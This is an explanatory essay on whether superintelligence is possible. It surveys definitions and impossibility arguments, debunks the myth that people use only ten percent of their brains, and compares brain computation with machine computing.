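# Is superintelligence possible? Arguments from human limits, human creativity and the ten-percent brain myth

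## What would it mean for superintelligence to be impossible?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human beings in practically every intellectual domain. Many of the largest AI companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability in all domains, within the next decade, and some researchers expect superintelligence to follow. Others hold that superintelligence can never exist, however long engineers try, because something about minds, machines, or what a maker can make rules it out.

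### What counts as superintelligence

The oldest definition still in use comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened this a little in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open what the system consists of and whether it is conscious.

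A machine that out-thinks everyone at everything except telling jokes would qualify as superintelligent under Bostrom's "practically every" but not under Good's "all". So an argument that machines can never do one particular human activity does very little to refute the possibility of superintelligence, unless most other activities depend on that one, which is roughly what some people claim about creativity.

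In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar than Bostrom. They picture a system more capable than large organisations of people, whereas Bostrom compared machines with individuals. He didn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A person could therefore doubt that any machine will outperform a whole research institute and still accept that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is possible. Nobody in this debate needs to argue that AI could be omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI far beyond human level might still be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

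Superintelligence requires superhuman ability across a wide range of tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot write a letter has only narrow superhuman ability.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, outlines the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves as it gains members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The forms suit different tasks. For example, one person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side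 finish only a bit sooner. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others.

This is a problem for anyone who accepts that a machine could equal a good scientist, because they would have to explain why nobody could run that machine a hundred times faster, or run ten thousand copies of it. A fair reply is that speed is not the same thing as intelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the fast form of superintelligence by reference to a *typical* human mind, and a typical mind might never arrive at general relativity, even with a thousand years to work on it. But the reply is weaker if the mind being sped up is one that could arrive at general relativity.

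### Four claims that people run together

People who call superintelligence impossible may mean any of these:

- no physical system could be superintelligent;
- human beings could never build a superintelligent system, even if physics allows one;
- present methods will not produce one;
- it will not come soon.

Only the claims about physics and about human builders are arguments that superintelligence is impossible. The claims about present methods and about timing are forecasts, and a person can accept both and still expect superintelligence in 2150. If superintelligence is physically impossible, nobody can build it. But it might be physically possible, and might even have evolved somewhere, and still be beyond what human engineers could build.

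A claim that superintelligence is impossible can be about what people can build rather than what physics allows. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that even AGI is impossible, and "not merely distant or difficult". Yet they describe themselves as strict materialists and have no doubt that the brain is a physical system. They argue that human intelligence comes out of a system so complex that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of it, and that computers can only run models. If they are right, engineers will never create intelligence with computers, even though human brains show that matter can be intelligent.

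*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the claim about present methods for decisions with missing data. When some patients drop out of a medical trial, for instance, no amount of computing recovers their outcomes, so somebody has to supply a believable assumption about them. The paper finds no reason to think that current types of machine will supply better assumptions than people do, but it also says it would be "foolhardy" to assert that no different form of intelligence ever will.

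*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) catalogues the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, and lists "Too Far", an objection about timing, separately from "Superintelligence is Impossible". Yampolskiy is a partisan who thinks the objectors are wrong, but he usefully observes that most people in the impossibility camp give superintelligence a very small probability rather than zero. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand is making a forecast, which new evidence can change. An impossibility argument has to give a reason that would hold however much AI methods changed.

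### What an impossibility argument has to show

Anyone who wants to prove that machines can never greatly surpass people must show that intelligence has a limit, that the limit applies to machines as well as brains, and that it lies at or near the human level.

It is easier to argue that intelligence has some limit than to show that the limit rules out superintelligence. Yampolskiy repeats a remark that the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected from AI researchers, that no physical quantity can be infinite, including intelligence, so concerns about superintelligence are overblown. Even if intelligence must be finite, the limit could be far above Einstein's level.

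Computing theory gives more precise limits. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) names two things that no machine will do, however intelligent: break the laws of physics, and compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by fixed rules. Given enough time, it can calculate anything that an ordinary program can.) The standard example of such a function is the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. These limits apply to machines and, as far as anyone knows, to people too, and they still leave an enormous range of things that a machine could do better than people. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about computational limits on self-improvement, which are no obstacle if they lie above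 the level of human capabilities.

A limit can also be close to human level but apply only to brains. For example, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of human brains but not of data centres.

The hardest position to defend is that machines may one day equal us but will never go far beyond us, though many people find it natural. According to Fox, this would require the general intelligence of machines to have an upper bound at about the human level. Skulls, food and the accidents of evolution presumably limit human intelligence, while chips, electricity and algorithms limit machines, so two limits with quite different causes would have to coincide. Fox does describe one way machines could stay level with people overall, which is that for every activity in which machines beat people, such as chess, there might be another in which people beat machines, such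 as perception. But Fox offers no mechanism that would maintain this balance, and notes that the idea becomes harder to defend as machines pull ahead in more activities.

Good had made a similar point in passing. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He did not derive the factor of two, and a mind with twice the hardware need not be much better. Still, a doubling is a modest requirement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so the same money would run twice the workload after about six months.

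Machines and humans might still share a limit because of a common cause, and this is probably the best defense of the view that machines will stop at human level. If machines learn everything they know from people, they might be unable to learn beyond that level. Or human brains might already be close to the best that any physical system can do, in which case the same physical limit would apply to both.

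Landgrebe and Smith don't have to claim that the limit on machine intelligence happens to fall at the human level, because they deny that machines can even reach that level. They instead have to find a limit that applies to machines but not to brains.

### The basic case for possibility

The argument that superintelligence is possible starts from human brains, which are physical systems and are intelligent, so physical systems can be intelligent. Evolution produced these brains without foresight, through small changes that each had to result in a living animal, and under tight constraints on size, energy and materials. It would be surprising if that process had found the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking, and engineers do not share most of its constraints. The main assumption is that intelligence depends on what a physical system does, whatever it is made of. Fox calls this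 substrate independence and accepts it. Someone who believes that living tissue contributes something no other material could, even if the other material went through all the same processes, will reject this assumption.

Landgrebe and Smith attack a stricter version of the case. In this version, the brain is a finite physical system, and physical laws govern how its state changes over time. According to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can simulate any such system, so a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture. They add that it helps only someone who already has the right equations and the starting state. For a single brain, that means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information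 with.

This seems right as an objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but it is a much weaker objection to the basic case. Evolution had no model of a brain either, and a machine could be intelligent without duplicating anyone. Landgrebe and Smith need the further claim that no computer can produce intelligent behaviour unless somebody has first modelled the human system that produces it. That is a claim about engineering, and the physics gives no evidence for or against it.

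### How a language model is trained

Most of the current argument is about large language models. These are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the models to predict the next piece of text.

Training starts with random weights. The developers feed in a stretch of text, cut into short pieces (tokens), and the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then compares this with the token that actually came next and computes an error score, the loss. Over N tokens the average loss is

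L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | the text before it)

where the sum runs over all N tokens. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, that token contributes about 0.7 to the sum. At a probability of one in a hundred it contributes about 4.6. The program works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, nudges all of them slightly, and moves on to more text. After trillions of tokens the network has picked up grammar, a great many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help to predict what people write.

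Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces several answers, people or other programs score them, and developers update the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks an automatic checker can do the scoring, because a proof in the language Lean or a piece of code with tests either passes or fails. Nobody has to know the answer to such a task in advance, as long as the checker can verify one.

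Landgrebe and Smith's most technical argument concerns the prediction stage. A model with a low average error on its training examples can be expected to do well only on new cases from the same distribution (the same source with the same frequencies). They argue that human life does not supply such cases because it is non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many cases need not describe what happens in any single history. They illustrate this with a gamble from economics in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged across all players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, which makes the gamble look worth playing, but a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5 percent a round (the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is about 0.95), and almost everyone ends up near zero.

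The mathematics correctly shows that success on old examples doesn't guarantee success when the world changes. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a system will fail, and people also learn from a finite past and then face a different future. Landgrebe and Smith attribute the human ability to cope with novelty to the complexity of the human organism, which leaves open whether something built quite differently could have the same ability.

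They also distrust the evidence that models have acquired general abilities, sometimes with good reason. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, as well as signs that models had seen some of the solutions during training. But leaked answers cannot explain results on problems that nobody had solved. Genewein and colleagues list several such results, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time.

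### The usual arguments

Few people who think superintelligence impossible got there by way of ergodicity. Their reasons are more often among these:

- People use only ten percent of their brains, so the human mind has reserves that no machine could match.
- A maker cannot produce something more intelligent than itself.
- Nobody can build intelligence without understanding it first, and we do not understand our own minds.
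- Creativity belongs to human beings alone.
- A machine that learns from human work cannot rise above the level of that work.
- Human intelligence is already close to the highest that any system could reach.

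## Do people use only ten percent of their brains?

No, a healthy person uses all of their brain over a day, and scans show some activity in every part of it at any moment, even during sleep. The ten-percent claim comes up in arguments about superintelligence because it would mean human minds have an enormous unused reserve. No such reserve exists, and whether one would be evidence against machine superintelligence is a separate question.

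People who say we use only ten percent of our brains sometimes mean that nine-tenths of brain tissue does nothing, and sometimes that most people achieve far less than they could. The claim about potential is vague but probably true, since most adults could learn Greek if they put in the hours. The claim about tissue is false and seems to have grown out of the claim about potential.

### How a remark about potential became a claim about tissue

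People usually trace the ten-percent claim to the American psychologist William James. In *The Energies of Men*, James (1907) wrote that people use "only a small part of our possible mental and physical resources". He meant something like stamina. His most familiar example was second wind. A tired walker who has to keep going often finds that the fatigue lifts, and James thought the same happened in mental work. He also collected cases of people who did extraordinary things under pressure, such as an officer who got through the 1857 siege of Delhi wounded, sick and living mostly on brandy. James admitted that he could not easily describe this energy in neural terms, and he thought it had limits.

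The ten percent figure probably didn't come from James. Barry Beyerstein, a brain researcher at Simon Fraser University, spent years looking for the source of the myth and reports in *Do we really use only 10 percent of our brains?* that he never found an exact percentage in James. Neither did Ricker, a psychology lecturer who searched James's writings on the subject and described the search on a mailing list. The chapter *Most People Use Only 10% of Their Brain Power* in *50 Great Myths of Popular Psychology* does credit James with a figure of about 10 percent of intellectual potential, but it doesn't name the text.

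By the 1920s the number was appearing in advertisements. The Pelman Institute, which sold mind training by post, told readers of the film magazine Screenland in *Scatter-brained!* (1926) that "most of us use only one-tenth of our brain power". It compared them to hundred-horsepower motors delivering ten. The Institute thought the other nine-tenths went on daydreams and wishing, so this was not quite a claim about idle tissue. The same school had apparently used 35 percent a few years before, judging by *1923 Ad Men Uses 35% of Brain Pelman Mind Training*, a listing for an original print by the dealer Period Paper. An advertisement in the 1929 World Almanac went back to ten percent and credited the figure to "scientists and psychologists".

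The journalist Lowell Thomas then attributed the number to James. In his introduction to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, first published in 1936, Thomas credited James with the view that most people develop only a tenth of their "latent mental ability". A few pages later, Carnegie's own preface quotes James's actual remark, which contains no number. By 1953 the publisher was advertising that the book had sold five million copies.

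Thomas was still writing about ability, though. Ricker noticed the same thing in nine of ten passages, mostly from self-help books, that the psychologists Kenneth Higbee and Samuel Clay had collected. Those nine were about "brain power", "mental potential" and the like, and only one was about using ten percent of the brain itself. The meaning may have changed through the phrase "brain power", which can refer to cleverness or to the working of an organ, because a reader can move from one sense to the other without noticing.

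Brain research accidentally contributed to the myth. In the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied small currents to the exposed brains of epilepsy patients. The current produced sensations in some places and nothing in others, which led to talk of a large "silent cortex". The Psychologist's *Great myths of the brain*, an extract from a book by Christian Jarrett, explains that researchers now call these regions association cortex and connect them with our most sophisticated mental functions. Early chemical stains also reportedly showed only about a tenth of the neurons (nerve cells) in a sample. The neurologist Richard Restak, quoted in BrainFacts' *Lucy and the 10 Percent Brain Myth*, thinks this led many people to believe that only those cells were active.

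Many people believe that Albert Einstein explained his genius by saying he used more than the usual ten percent. Staff at the Albert Einstein archives searched for the quotation at Beyerstein's request and found no record of it. The film *Lucy* (2014) has probably done more to spread the myth recently than Einstein or James. In the trailer, Morgan Freeman's character says in a lecture that most people use only ten percent of their brain's capacity. A drug then gives the heroine access to the rest, and she can throw cars with her mind.

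### The evidence against idle tissue

Beyerstein assembled several kinds of evidence against the myth, and they do not all depend on the same methods.

If nine-tenths of the brain did nothing, a small stroke in a random place would go unnoticed about nine times in ten. Beyerstein writes that there seems to be no area that a stroke or injury can destroy without leaving some kind of deficit. The chapter in *50 Great Myths* adds the case of Terri Schiavo, a woman in Florida whose heart stopped in 1990. Lack of oxygen destroyed about half of her cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and she spent 15 years in a persistent vegetative state. Her case alone is weak evidence, because a believer in the myth could reply that the damage happened to hit the working tenth. Small injuries are stronger evidence because, taken together, they cover the whole brain.

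Beyerstein also cites evidence from surgeons who stimulate points on the brain while the patient is awake, which is possible because the brain has no pain receptors. He writes that they have found no dormant areas. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because Penfield got no response from parts of the association cortex. But a region that doesn't respond to a crude electric current can still have a function, and damage to the association cortex can impair language and abstract thought.

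Scans of people at rest give more direct evidence. Researchers writing in The Conversation asked volunteers to lie still and not dwell on any one thought while a PET scanner measured how much fuel each part of the brain used. Inactive tissue would have shown up black, and the scan they published had no black areas. Jarrett adds that a group of regions called the default mode network becomes more active when people try to disengage from the outside world.

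The brain also uses a lot of energy. Mila Halgren, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Do we only use 10 percent of our brain?*, gives the usual figures of about 2 percent of body weight and 20 percent of the calories. In somebody who burns 2,000 kilocalories a day, the brain uses 400. If nine-tenths of the tissue were useless but used as much energy for its weight as the rest, it would waste 360 kilocalories a day, and for most of human history food was scarce. Natural selection should have favoured people with smaller brains that needed less energy, whose smaller heads would also have made birth less dangerous. If the idle tissue instead used almost no energy, the working tenth would make up 0.2 percent of the body but burn 20 percent of its energy, a hundred times the body's average rate for its weight. A PET scan would then show a small, very active region in a mostly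 inactive brain.

The evolutionary argument doesn't prove much alone, because evolution does leave some useless things lying around. They are rarely this expensive.

Researchers have also spent decades mapping which parts of the brain do what. These maps can be very detailed. For example, the neurons that control the thumb sit beside those that control the forefinger, according to Scientific American's *Do People Only Use 10 Percent of Their Brains?* If most of the brain had no function, the maps would have large blank areas, and they don't. Even a simple action like tapping a finger on a desk involves the sensory and motor areas, several lobes of the cortex, the basal ganglia deep in the brain and the cerebellum at the back.

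Finally, when injury or disease leaves neurons unused, either they degenerate or neighbouring areas take them over. After someone loses a hand, for example, the brain area that serves the face sometimes takes over the neighbouring area that received the hand's signals, and a touch on the cheek can then feel like a touch on the missing hand. If nine-tenths of the brain had been idle since birth, pathologists would find widespread degeneration in the brains of adults who had died without any brain disease.

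Beyerstein also argued that if most neurons never did anything, researchers recording single cells with electrodes would have noticed. This argument is less secure than it sounds, because an ordinary recording electrode detects a neuron only when the neuron fires. Researchers can easily miss quiet neurons, and there are many of them.

### Why most of a brain scan looks dark

Pictures of a grey brain with a few bright patches usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Researchers scan people during a task and during a comparison period, often rest. They subtract one scan from the other and colour the places where the difference passes a statistical threshold. The grey parts may have been active during both scans, though it is easy to look at the picture and conclude that they were doing nothing.

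Suppose one region goes from 100 units of activity at rest to 103 during the task, while another stays at 100. The software colours the first region and leaves the second grey, but the second is 97 percent as active. If the researchers choose a stricter threshold, the coloured patches shrink even though brain activity is the same.

The researchers in The Conversation article used both PET and fMRI. PET showed that the whole brain was active at rest. When their volunteers worked on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, fMRI showed activity above that resting level in several areas.

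Even people trying to debunk the myth can misread these brain images. In 2010 the television programme *MythBusters* scanned someone doing a hard mental task and announced that the person was using as much as 35 percent of their brain. The figure presumably depended on where the presenters drew the line between active and inactive, and it does not mean that the other 65 percent was idle.

### Few neurons fire strongly at once

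The myth resembles a true claim. In the Scientific American article, the neurologist Barry Gordon calls the ten-percent claim "so wrong it is almost laughable", yet he also thinks a person who is resting and thinking may be using only 10 percent of the brain at that moment. This is hard to reconcile with the PET results if "using" means showing any activity. It makes more sense if "using" means firing strongly, in which case ten percent may even be too high.

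Neurons signal by firing brief electrical impulses. Each impulse lets charged particles flow through the cell's outer membrane, and the cell then uses energy to pump them back. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the neuroscientist Peter Lennie compared the energy an impulse uses with the energy available to the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He estimated that the average cortical neuron has enough energy for only about 0.16 impulses a second, or one every six seconds. Active neurons fire much faster than that, so he concluded that only a small share of cortical neurons, possibly below 1 percent, can be strongly active at the same time. The exact number is uncertain because Lennie had to take some of his energy figures from work on other animals.

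Later recordings support the same conclusion. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) played sounds to awake rats and recorded from the auditory cortex, using a technique that finds neurons whether or not they are firing. At any instant, a sound typically made fewer than 5 percent of the neurons fire more than 20 times a second. When no sound was played, some neurons fired less than once in 100 seconds. Halgren describes a similar range, from neurons that fire once every few minutes or less to others that fire hundreds of times a second.

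None of this is spare capacity, because a quiet neuron is part of the message. Take 100 neurons, each of which is either firing or silent. If all of them fire, they can form only one pattern, so they can't distinguish one thing from another. If exactly ten fire, the number of possible patterns is

100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

or about 17 trillion, and each could stand for something different. The pattern depends on the 90 silent neurons as much as on the ten active ones.

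If 50 of the 100 fire, the number of patterns rises to about 10²⁹, but this takes five times as many impulses. Ten active neurons carry about 44 bits (the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one pattern), or 4.4 per impulse, while fifty carry about 96, or 1.9 per impulse. So a brain with limited energy conveys more information per impulse by keeping most of its neurons quiet, which neuroscientists call sparse coding. Real neurons are more complicated than switches, and the rate and timing of their impulses also matter, but the same principle applies to them.

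A brain with enough energy for more firing might do more, since 96 bits is more than 44. If so, the brain is limited by its energy supply, which bears on how close human intelligence is to its ceiling. It wouldn't mean that people have a dormant region they could activate. The active neurons also change from moment to moment, so cells that are silent now may fire a minute later. Large numbers of neurons firing together is roughly what happens in an epileptic seizure, which doesn't make people more intelligent.

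### Support cells and missing brains

People may also get "ten percent" from an inflated estimate of the number of glia, the cells that support neurons. Textbooks long said that glia outnumber neurons ten to one, and both the Scientific American article and the chapter in *50 Great Myths* repeat the ratio. A reader could conclude from it that only a tenth of the brain's cells do any thinking. Jarrett calls the ratio mistaken. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted the cells in four men's brains and found, on average, about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, so the real ratio is close to one to one. Whatever the ratio, glia have their own functions, and nobody could turn them into neurons by trying harder.

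The most dramatic story concerns hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid inside the skull. In 1980 the journal *Science* reported on a student examined by the British neurologist John Lorber. The student had an IQ of 126, a first-class degree in mathematics and, in Lorber's words, "virtually no brain". Beyerstein doubted that so much of the brain was missing, because the scans in a later documentary about Lorber's patients could not show whether cortex had been lost or only squashed thin by the fluid.

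Hydrocephalus can also develop slowly, which gives the brain time to reorganise. Children can even do well after surgeons remove an entire hemisphere, because the remaining half rewires itself. These cases show that a young or slowly changing brain can manage with less tissue, but they don't show that the tissue is idle in other people.

### How many people believe it

Higbee and Clay (1998) asked psychology students what percentage of their potential brain power most people use. Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2002) surveyed more than 2,000 members of the public in Brazil and 35 neuroscientists from several countries. In *Neuromyths in Education*, Dekker, Lee and colleagues (2012) asked British and Dutch teachers about the statement "We only use 10% of our brain". Kelly Macdonald and colleagues (2017) surveyed 3,877 people online, as described in the British Psychological Society's *Oh dear, even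 people with neuroscience training believe an awful lot*. In *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that university teachers in Ecuador gave between November 2025 and February 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Share who accepted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Higbee and Clay (1998) | Psychology students | About a third chose 10 percent |
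| Herculano-Houzel (2002) | College-educated Brazilians | 59 percent |
| Herculano-Houzel (2002) | 35 neuroscientists | 6 percent |
| Dekker and colleagues (2012) | 137 teachers in the UK | 48 percent (26 percent did not know) |
| Dekker and colleagues (2012) | 105 teachers in the Netherlands | 46 percent (12 percent did not know) |
| Macdonald and colleagues (2017) | 3,045 members of the public | 36 percent |
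| Macdonald and colleagues (2017) | 598 teachers | 33 percent |
| Macdonald and colleagues (2017) | 234 people with many courses on the brain | 14 percent |
| Pesantez Aviles and colleagues (2026) | 269 university teachers in Ecuador | 72.8 percent (for "only a small part") |

We can't tell from these numbers whether belief is rising or falling, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Wording makes a big difference. When Landau and Bavaria (2003) gave students the statement that most people use only 10 percent of their potential brain power, as many as 77 percent agreed. Higbee and Clay let their students choose from a range of percentages, and the answers varied widely. Both questions were also about *potential* brain power, so a student could have agreed with James and still known that the whole brain is active.

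The high figure from Ecuador needs similar care, because the statement there did not mention ten percent, the teachers had chosen to take part, and every item in the questionnaire was a positive statement. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and Pesantez Aviles and colleagues found signs of this in their data. About two people make up the 6 percent of neuroscientists who believed the myth, a figure that many articles repeat with alarm.

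Knowing about the brain seems to protect people only partly from believing myths about it. In Macdonald's survey, people who had taken many courses on the brain were much less likely than the general public to believe the ten-percent claim, though about one in seven still did. Dekker and colleagues found that teachers who scored higher on general facts about the brain believed slightly more brain myths overall. Their explanation is that teachers who are keen to use neuroscience in the classroom find it hard to tell real findings from false ones.

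## If the ten-percent claim were true, what would it show about machines?

Even if the ten-percent claim were true, it would show very little about machines, and that little would favour superintelligence. There are at least four ways to argue from the claim to a conclusion about AI, three against superintelligence and one for it.

No scholar seems to have published any of the four arguments in full. They appear in films, self-help articles and forum posts, usually half-stated, so the numbered versions below are reconstructions. Professional writers who are sceptical about AI tend to have other reasons. For example, Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, doubts that superintelligent machines are possible, but he mainly argues that nobody knows how to build one and that many key innovations are missing.

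People use their whole brains, so none of the four arguments works as it stands. We can still ask whether their conclusions would follow if the ten-percent claim were true.

### "We can't even use our own brains, so we can't build better ones"

1. People use only a tenth of their brains.
2. Nobody who leaves most of their own brain unused can build something more intelligent than themselves.
3. So people cannot build a superintelligence.

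The nearest public example leaves out the first premise. CGTN (2019) reported that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told a 2019 conference in Shanghai that computers can never surpass human intelligence because humans made them.

If the first premise is true, a tenth of a brain must be enough to build jet engines and particle accelerators, because people have built both. Finding out what fraction we use wouldn't make engineers' next project any harder.

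The second premise also tends to fail outside the subject of intelligence, because people routinely build things that exceed their own bodies and skills. The editor's introduction to Vannevar Bush's essay *As We May Think* (The Atlantic, 1945) mentions trip hammers that "multiply the fists" and microscopes that "sharpen the eye". Programmers write chess engines that beat them at chess. Intelligence might be an exception, but anyone claiming that would need a reason other than unused brain tissue.

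### "Our hidden reserve will keep us ahead"

1. People use only a tenth of their brains.
2. The other nine-tenths could make people far more intelligent.
3. So machines will never overtake us.

The second premise comes from self-help writing. A Leaderonomics article quotes a passage that describes the other 90 percent as "full of untapped potential and undiscovered abilities", though the passage is about personal achievement, not AI. People on internet forums sometimes apply the idea to AI and argue that humans could outdo the most advanced systems by unlocking their brains' potential.

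Even without the myth, people have a large ability to learn. BrainFacts notes that IQ scores have climbed since the early 1900s. But learning forms new circuits that share cells, rather than drawing on a store of blank tissue. On the same site, the neurologist Richard Restak explains that a friend studying Greek uses many of the same cells that Restak uses to speak clumsy French. Another neurologist, Steven Novella, calls human potential "open ended, but not infinite" in NeuroLogica Blog's *Reviving the 10% Brain Myth* (2010).

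If the myth were true, the reserve would still be finite. Nobody could use more than ten times as much brain tissue as they do now, whereas engineers can keep adding hardware to a machine. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so if hardware were all that mattered, engineers could match the gain from the brain's entire hidden reserve in about 23 months at that rate. That growth will slow at some point, but an argument that machines will never overtake us depends on it stopping before they do.

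The reserve would also have to be usable, and if the claim is true, nobody in history has used it. People can therefore credit it with any ability they like. BBC Science Focus' *Why the myth that we only use 10 per cent* criticizes psychics and faith healers for doing this, since they can attribute whatever neuroscience contradicts to the other 90 percent. If people did somehow unlock the reserve, they would presumably also become better at building AI.

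### "A machine that used all of its capacity would easily surpass us"

1. People use only a tenth of their brains.
2. A machine could use all of its capacity.
3. So a machine could easily become more intelligent than people.

The ten-percent claim could be used to argue for superintelligence, but it is hard to find anyone who has done so. The film *Lucy* is about a person with a fully active brain. In John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", machines outstrip people because a machine can change "far more swiftly than life", as quoted in Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom didn't rely on unused brain tissue either.

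Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the percentage of a system in use doesn't measure the system's size. A pocket calculator that used all of its circuits would still be a pocket calculator. The argument also needs a premise about how much hardware the machine has.

Suppose the brain contains 100 units of hardware, and only ten of them produce human intelligence. If a machine's units all worked and were as well organised as ours, it would need only ten to match a person, and with 100 it would have ten times the hardware a person thinks with. On these assumptions, the ten-percent claim makes superintelligence look easier to build. In fact, people use all 100 units, so a machine with 100 would only match a person.

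The step from ten times the hardware to superior intelligence depends on the assumption that more hardware gives more intelligence, which isn't generally true. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours, and extra hardware can be badly organised or just duplicate what is already there. But anyone who believes in the hidden reserve has to accept some version of the assumption, since they think people would become far more intelligent if more of their brain tissue started working. If extra tissue would help people, extra hardware should help machines too, unless there is some relevant difference between the two.

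Because the ten-percent claim is false, this argument for superintelligence fails, and so do the arguments against it that rest on the same claim. Debunking the myth doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible.

### "A fully used human brain is the highest possible intelligence"

1. People use only a tenth of their brains.
2. A human brain in full use would be as intelligent as anything can be.
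3. So no machine could surpass a fully used human brain.

Popular culture comes closest to linking the ten-percent claim with superintelligence in a line from the trailer for *Lucy*, quoted by BrainFacts: "Imagine if we could access 100 percent." The line hints at almost unlimited powers for people, but doesn't compare them with machines.

Everyone already uses their whole brain, so the second premise would mean that every healthy person is as intelligent as anything can be. Yet some people are much better at physics than others, and mice presumably use their whole brains too. Mila Halgren, the doctoral student who gave the figures for the brain's energy use, told the MIT McGovern Institute that the human brain may be fundamentally unable to solve certain problems, much as some things will always be beyond a mouse. Halgren added that the question is still debated.

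If the ten-percent claim were true, this argument against superintelligence would be weaker. A superintelligence has to far exceed the best *actual* people, who would all be using only a tenth of their brains. A machine could then fall well short of the supposed maximum and still be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Percentages of brain use don't help us compare brains with machines, and vague claims about power aren't much better. When a news report suggested that Meta planned an AI "more powerful than the human brain", Burnett (2025) objected in *This article is more powerful than the human brain* that anything can be more powerful than anything else if nobody cares about the specifics.

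Computing power can be measured in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and looked at four methods of estimating the number.

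Carlsmith put the most weight on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. He assumed that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, a range that includes Peter Lennie's estimate for the cortex. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith guessed that learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical processes would not add much.

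The other methods gave a wider spread.

| What the estimate starts from | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Image-recognition networks, scaled up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Networks that predict the output of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Communication within the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
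| The least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit, on the brain's 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |

The last row isn't a firm ceiling, because the brain may not work through anything like standard computer operations. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stressed that experts have reached no consensus. He was also estimating a sufficient amount, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but doesn't show the smallest number that would work.

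The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers a factor of ten thousand, so a factor of ten would hardly matter even if the myth were true. If nine-tenths of the neurons did nothing and the rest fired at the usual rate, Carlsmith's central estimate would fall from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴. A single graphics chip costing about $10,000 could reach that figure in 2020.

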